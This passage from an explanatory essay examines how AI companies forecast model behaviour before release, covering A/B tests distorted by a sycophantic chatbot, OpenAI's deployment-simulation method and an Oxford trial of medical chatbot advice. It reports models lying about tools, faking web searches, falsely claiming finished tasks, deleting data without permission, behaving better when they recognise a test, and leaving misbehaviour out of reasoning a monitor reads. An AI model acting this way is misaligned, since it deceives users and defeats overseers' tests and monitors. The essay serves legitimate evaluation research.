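Three conditions have to hold. The groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The relationship between *S* and *Y* must be the same in the past data as in the experiment. And the new version must affect *Y* only through *S*.

A sycophantic model breaks the last condition. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot about a plan, and half of the plans are bad. The old version approves the good plans and criticises the bad ones, while the new version approves all of them. People give a thumbs-up to 80% of approving replies and 50% of critical ones. Everyone with a good plan goes ahead and does well. People with bad plans go ahead 40% of the time after criticism and 90% of the time after approval, and those who go ahead all lose money.

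| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 65% | 80% |
| People who lose money | 200 | 450 |
| People who avoid a loss | 80% | 55% |

Now suppose the company has past data only from the old version. If people who liked a critical reply were no more likely to follow it than people who disliked it, about 85% of those who gave a thumbs-up avoided a loss, compared with 71% of the rest. A thumbs-up therefore looks like a good sign. Applied to the new version, the surrogate index predicts that

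$$0.80 \times 0.846 + 0.20 \times 0.714 \approx 0.82$$

or 82% of people will avoid a loss, slightly more than with the old version. In reality, the figure falls to 55%. A thumbs-up used to be associated with a sound plan, and the new version gives people a reason to click it that has nothing to do with whether their plan is sound.

Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with clickbait. Clicks may predict purchases when adverts are informative, but a misleading advert can raise clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. They recommend using several short-run measures together. In the example, the company could ask people a week later whether they had gone ahead with their plan. Using that answer instead of the thumbs-up lowers the forecast from 82% to 73%, which is still too high but in the right direction. If the company also had each plan independently assessed,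 the forecast would be exact.

The method can work well when the short-run and long-run measures are closely related. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California, using data from three sites to predict results at a fourth. Employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters produced an estimate close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. A thumbs-up is much less closely connected with whether someone's life goes well than early employment is with later employment.

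Without long-run data from the experiment, a company can't test whether the conditions hold. Another danger is a hidden factor that affects both measures, such as free time, which makes people use a service more now and stay with it longer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can lead a company to choose a change that raises engagement and lowers retention. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run at least some long experiments to learn whether its forecasts work. They add that a forecast built on one kind of change, such as notifications, may fail for another.

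### Effects on people outside the test group

An ordinary A/B test assumes that the version one person gets does not affect anyone else. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, point out that this assumption fails on social networks, where one person's treatment can affect their friends. It can fail for chatbots too. A manager whose bad plan is praised by the new version may impose that plan on staff who still have the old version. The damage then appears in both groups, and the difference between them understates it. If a false claim spread evenly to everyone, the test would show no effect.

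Ugander and colleagues propose dividing the network into clusters of people who mostly interact with each other, then randomly assigning each cluster one version. If the company instead tosses a coin for each person, the chance that someone and their ten friends all get the new version is one in 2,048, so the test contains almost nobody whose experience resembles a full release. If all 11 belong to one cluster, the chance is one in two.

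Clustering costs statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. People in the same cluster tend to be alike, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 strangers. For clusters of *m* people, a standard approximation is

$$\text{effective sample} = \frac{\text{number of users}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* measures how alike the members of a cluster are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With a million users in clusters of 1,000 and a *ρ* of just 0.01, the test is only as informative as an ordinary one with about 91,000 users. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (2015) gives another reason for the loss, which is that clustering rules out many of the ways chance could have assigned people. Ugander and colleagues found that clustering can make estimates far more precise, but they were comparing it with other ways of measuring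 the effect of a full release when spillover exists. If there is no spillover, clustering sacrifices power for nothing.

*Estimating Causal Effects in Networks with Cluster-Based Bandits* (2025) notes that some spillover also remains, because people in different clusters still interact. For a chatbot, workplaces or schools might serve as clusters and capture effects on colleagues and classmates. But once a fabricated reference was in a published paper, people in any cluster could read it, however users were divided. Google's team faced a similar limit, because experiments that randomise users cannot measure how advertisers or publishers react to a change.

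### Rare harms lost in averages

A test that compares averages can also miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new version raises the share of users who suffer a particular harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. With 20,000 users in each group, the company would expect two cases in one group and four in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It would need about 235,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Across 500 million users, the same increase would harm 50,000 more people.

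This assumes that the company is counting the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and only later began searching conversations for signs of distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. They do not attribute these cases to HH specifically, and it is impossible to tell from case reports how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But they also describe people who came back every day for many hours while the chatbot reinforced their beliefs, and such visits would improve a model's results in an A/B test that rewards return visits.

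### What OpenAI changed

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future. In its first statement, it had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

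There is good evidence that OpenAI added the sycophancy tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In an offline evaluation, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64%. OpenAI then measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found it 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

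This is a better use of an A/B test than April's because it measures the behaviour itself rather than whether people like it. The offline result also predicted the live one fairly well. The comparison is rough because one figure is a score and the other is a frequency. If the same kind of automated grader produced both, they would also share its mistakes. The test also doesn't show whether less sycophancy led people to make better decisions.

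OpenAI extended its testing to emotional reliance that October. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists a set of test conversations on emotional reliance among those added for an update on sensitive subjects. These documents show that the company now runs such tests, but they do not show that a bad result would stop a launch.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people adjust the chatbot's warmth. Warmth is different from sycophancy, but a thumbs-up can reward either. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys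 general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

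## Replaying real conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Deployment simulation tests a new model without exposing users to it, unlike an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users to see how they respond. OpenAI takes past conversations with the old model, has the candidate model write the next reply, and counts the faults in those replies to estimate how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI counts faults in production traffic to measure how accurate the estimate was.

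### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is the candidate.

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 answers that message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product. Any earlier replies in the conversation are still GPT-5.2's.
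3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new faults to its list and freezes the graders, which are prompts telling another model how to recognise each fault. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results.

In the paper's notation, *r<sub>c</sub>*(X→Y) is the rate of fault *c* when model X continues conversations that people had with model Y, and *r<sub>c</sub>*(X) is the rate once X is in use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore

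$$r_c(5.4 \to 5.2) \approx r_c(5.4)$$

Using the same graders before and after release matters because a stricter grader after release would flag more cases and make a good forecast look too low. But if the grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect even though the predicted and measured rates are both half the true rate.

### The test on 1.3 million conversations

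Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 200,000 conversations came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. The sample includes only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so the sample may under-represent some of the conversations where a fault matters most.

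The graders looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging harmful emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty or shirking, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Some of these categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Fabricated facts" covers only cases in which the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, so a made-up reference would not count if nothing in the reasoning indicated that it was false. Sycophancy is not on the list. The closest category is "mental health", which covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, describes it as suitable for any property of a model in use, so OpenAI could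 add a sycophancy grader.

OpenAI compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The first was its existing test with "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The second was to assume that the new model would show each fault as often as the old one had.

Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to convert failure rates on these deliberately difficult prompts into rates in ordinary use. Each line related the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate. They had data from only three earlier models to fit the lines.

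### Where the forecasts worked

The method predicted the direction of large changes well. Among disallowed-content categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, including those the challenging prompts do not cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of such changes.

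Those first two percentages represent 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show any change. Excluding those three cases, the challenging prompts were right 7 times out of 10 and the simulation 9 times. For changes smaller than 1.5×, neither did much better than chance, with the simulation right 8 times out of 14 and the challenging prompts 9 times.

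Before release, a company knows only which changes the simulation predicts, so it can't apply the 1.5× cut-off to the real changes. In the published comparisons for disallowed content, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5×, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. The predicted sizes could still be far off. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80%, but they fell by about 10%.

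OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×. For a fault that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 model-category pairs. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some faults are always much more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

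### Where they failed

Overall, the simulation did no better than that assumption. The table shows three of its best results for GPT-5.4, then three of its worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
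| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is *p*, and graders flag *K* of *N* replies after release, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

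Lower scores are better, and a forecast close to zero scores very badly if the fault is common. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

This result depends largely on a few categories. The simulation gained a lot of accuracy over the old rate by predicting the rise in lying about tools, but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues also point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the old rate hard to beat. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

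The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a calculation and behaves as though it had searched the web. The rate was forecast to fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2. Chance can't explain an error this large, because in 200,000 replies, about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, the forecast rate would produce three or four cases and the actual rate about 70.

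The error in the emotional reliance forecast is more worrying from the standpoint of societal effects. The simulation forecast a small improvement, but the real rate rose to two and a half times its previous level. Forecasts were also too low in 8 of the 11 disallowed-content categories, so the simulation tended to make GPT-5.4 look safer than it was.

### How far in advance OpenAI made the forecasts

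OpenAI made some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts behind these results after the model's release. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026. Williams and colleagues describe that as before the release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the conversations used to check the forecasts began on 12 March. On 20 April, OpenAI registered new forecasts from an improved version of the simulation, and the team first looked at the outcomes the next day.

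So the team could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but it had more than six extra weeks to improve the method. After seeing the outcomes, it found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. One error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better by comparison.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against the old rate | p-value against challenging prompts |
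|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts, which are closest to what a company would have when deciding on a release, did not clearly beat either alternative. The p-value for the final comparison with challenging prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

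### Finding faults that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking also provides the main evidence that the audit can find new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only important new fault that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during the period. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, the audit found it. GPT-5 did not behave this way, so the fault showed up only in GPT-5.1's new replies to those conversations.

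However, one success with a fairly common fault is weak evidence, and the team already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this test. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no kind of fault that was missing from the list.

### Artificial conditions and changing traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce the live product, or because people start having different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

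$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}$$

The left-hand side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first fraction on the right compares simulated replies to old conversations with simulated replies to new ones, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The last fraction compares simulated with real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the effect of artificial conditions.

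The two errors can cancel. If artificial conditions halve the rate of a fault and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, artificial conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate replies, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and it has since fixed this. This is encouraging because software is easier to correct than a forecast of what people will talk about.

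Traffic is still a problem, because a fault's rate varies even while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Only the biggest changes between models stood out clearly from this variation.

Part of the reason is that conditions keep changing after launch. OpenAI edits the system prompt and makes other adjustments, and the mix of conversations can shift with the seasons, the news and new tools. The data cannot show how much each contributes. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods to cover a broad range of uses, but they now think the most recent ones alone would probably have given better forecasts.

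### Simulating a model's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model also uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and those files may have changed by the time of the replay. OpenAI also can't safely let an untested model act on the live systems, since it might delete or leak something.

The team addressed this by having another language model simulate the tools. When the candidate tries to open a file, for example, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned. They tried this with GPT-5.5 as the candidate, on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

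A simulator that had to guess everything was easy to spot. Williams and colleagues showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator more to work with:

- the original task, so that it could repeat or adapt the results that the tools had really returned;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands;
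- a searchable collection of tool requests and responses from other tasks;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything.

With all of this, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. The original task also helped the simulator reproduce problems such as failed connections, which matter because models often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails. The original task becomes less useful when the candidate takes very different steps from the old model.

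The 49.5% result shows that one judge could not tell the difference, after the team had spent eight rounds tuning both the judge and the simulator. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself provides better evidence. OpenAI found that the simulated rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Another weakness of ordinary safety tests is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A replayed conversation should be harder to recognise as a test, since a real person wrote the user's messages.

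Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

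That experiment measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, so the team also searched the models' written reasoning for unprompted mentions of being tested. In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. The rates for replayed conversations were again much closer to those for real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure.

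Replays of coding tasks with a later model looked less natural. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so Astra may just show this awareness more often than they did, in real use as well as in tests. OpenAI puts more weight on another result, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time.

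### From research to launch decisions

OpenAI included experimental estimates of this kind in its reports on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents them more prominently. It also replays the same traffic with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and compares the results. If the simulation makes both models look 30% safer than they are, the comparison between them will still be correct.

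OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer unsafe replies about mental health, make 30% fewer false claims of having finished a task, and do no calculator hacking. It also forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, which would mean 200,000 more cases in a billion replies. OpenAI considered the forecast rate low enough to go ahead.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories at once. Even if nothing had really changed, about two in 20 such comparisons would count as significant.

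The GPT-5.6 report should also have shown how accurate the GPT-5.5 forecasts were. OpenAI said it could not check them fairly because it had changed the simulation too much since then. Thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the report, complains more generally that many of its measurements cannot be compared with earlier ones. Improving a method makes it harder to keep results comparable, but an unchecked forecast is no more informative than an ordinary test score. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority.

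One of the GPT-5.6 forecasts did get a partial check. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions in coding tasks, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

For Astra, by contrast, the simulation suggested an improvement. Across 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and according to the same report, Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. This is a bigger concern for subtle deception than for serious actions such as deleting data or bypassing a safeguard, which are usually evident from what the model did.

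### Public conversations for outside auditors

Almost all the evidence for this method comes from OpenAI, which also holds the private conversations. An outside auditor could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues took their figures on real use from this collection.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a fault less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

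*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Forecasts this accurate can separate common faults from rare ones, but they are usually too rough to show whether an update has made a fault more common. The WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although they were at least a year older than the model.

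Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six faults connected with tools and longer tasks than for the other faults. WildChat is of little use for forecasting these six because its conversations are mostly short. About two-thirds of those sampled contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outside auditors also can't usually see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing what the model was unsure about.

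Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Anthropic's tool Petri, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. However, neither ranking was checked against how the models behaved in use. Sheahan and Carroll add that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. An auditor checking a forecast for another company's model would still need that company's private data.

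### Faults too rare to appear

Even with ideal data, a simulation can only find faults that occur in its sample. If a fault affects a share *p* of replies, the chance that *n* independent replies contain no example is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a search that finds nothing, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

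If a fault appears in none of 100,000 replies, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.003%, or three in 100,000, assuming the grader would have detected it. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when searching for new faults. An automated audit could easily miss a single odd reply, so they assumed it would detect a fault only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, that gave a detection limit of about 0.003%, whereas the calculation above would have given 0.0004%.

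A simulation of one million replies would miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million replies about 90% of the time. If it found no cases, the company could say only that the rate was probably below three in a million, which is 30 times the real rate. The company would need to simulate 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the model went on to write a billion replies, the fault would occur about 100 times, which might be tolerable for a rude answer but not for detailed help with a weapon.

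Measuring how often a fault occurs takes far more data than finding one case of it. With *K* cases, the typical random error is about 1/√*K* of the rate, so an estimate accurate to within about 10% needs 100 cases. If the fault occurs once in 10 million replies, finding 100 cases takes about a billion replies. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

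Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million replies overall, but only in the 1% of conversations that involve weapons. Its rate in those conversations is one in 100,000, so sampling 300,000 replies from them would give a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 30 million replies from all conversations. The company would then multiply the measured rate by 0.01 to get the overall rate. However, if the fault also occurs in harmless-looking conversations, the estimate will be too low. Old conversations also may not bring out a fault that depends on an ability the old model lacked. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial testing for rare and severe dangers.

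### What the user does next

The simulation stops after a single reply from the candidate model. The old model wrote all the assistant's earlier replies, so the candidate never continues a conversation it has shaped. A sycophantic model may praise a bad idea slightly too much, praise it more strongly after the user's excited response, and go on like this for hours. The simulation could show the slight excess of praise but would miss the escalation.

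In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of how often faults appear in replies. But they were not trying to forecast what happens to the person reading those replies. Continuing a conversation also requires a simulated user, who may not react as a real person would.

A deployment simulation can therefore provide the behaviour rate for an estimate of harm, but not the chance that a faulty reply hurts someone. Even if OpenAI had correctly forecast that 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would encourage emotional reliance, it would not have known whether the people who received those replies would ignore them or begin to see less of their friends.

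## Error propagation: the Oxford trial of medical advice

To find out what people do with a model's replies, researchers have to give them a model and a decision to make. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that did this for medical advice. The trial also tested whether exam questions or simulated patients could have predicted how real people would fare.

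### Ten scenarios, three chatbots and a control group

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

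Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants imagined they were the patient in a medical scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two per person. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

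| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | up to about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's percentages are estimates from other statistics in the paper. For example, the controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that at most about 48% of controls named one. So people were worse at naming the condition with a chatbot, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to what they decided to do. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

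Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the list, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that names five has more chances to be right. The gap is much smaller for choosing a course of action, which avoids this problem because everyone picks one option. Bean and colleagues registered their plan for the human trial in advance but added the tests without human participants later.

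### One headache, two answers

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how GPT-4o answered two participants given this case. When one mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room.

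Both participants had read the word "suddenly" in their instructions, but only one passed it on. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, but GPT-4o did not. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's unclear account and a ready-made case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Exam questions skip this stage because their writers have already picked out the relevant facts.

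Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and in seven of those the participant added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. Another told a participant in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

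Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. That is 72% of what they could do alone. People then named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers, about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The losses multiply:

$$0.949 \times 0.72 \times 0.50 \approx 0.34$$

The last factor is approximate, since some people may have thought of the right condition without the model's help. But it shows that more of the loss happened after the model gave a right answer than before.

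People also had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. People therefore filtered out few of the models' mistakes. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

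### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

For the exam comparison, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

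Simulated patients should be a better test because they have to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

A company could correct for this optimism if the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. The researchers tested this by fitting a line for each model that predicted people's accuracy on a scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. For choosing an action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming a condition, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did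 not help predict which scenarios people would find hard. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but all are well below 1.

The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. GPT-4o played every patient, and ten runs of one model provide much less information than ten people would.

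A company deciding on a release mainly wants to know which of two models will serve people better, and the trial has some evidence on this too. When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. With real users, the reported test statistics imply a difference of no more than about three points. A company that chose GPT-4o because it scored higher alone would have expected a benefit that its users did not get.

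### Simulated users outside medicine

Oxford's simulated patients followed a short, generic prompt, so their failure doesn't prove that every simulated user is a poor stand-in. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested simulated customers on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight. They replaced the benchmark's simulated customers with 451 real people, then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, success and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

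The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and responded to the agent's mistakes by trying something else instead of complaining as real people did. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with real customers. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

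Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, so a company couldn't correct the forecast by subtracting a constant. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

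*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had more encouraging results with simulators that were given profiles of real users, including their background and writing style. On maths tutoring and document writing, the simulators' ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. Profiles like these might have improved Oxford's simulated patients. But the Oxford trial measured what people concluded about their illness, whereas ratings measure opinions of the assistant, and thumbs-up ratings had already misled OpenAI about GPT-4o.

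### Do newer models close the gap?

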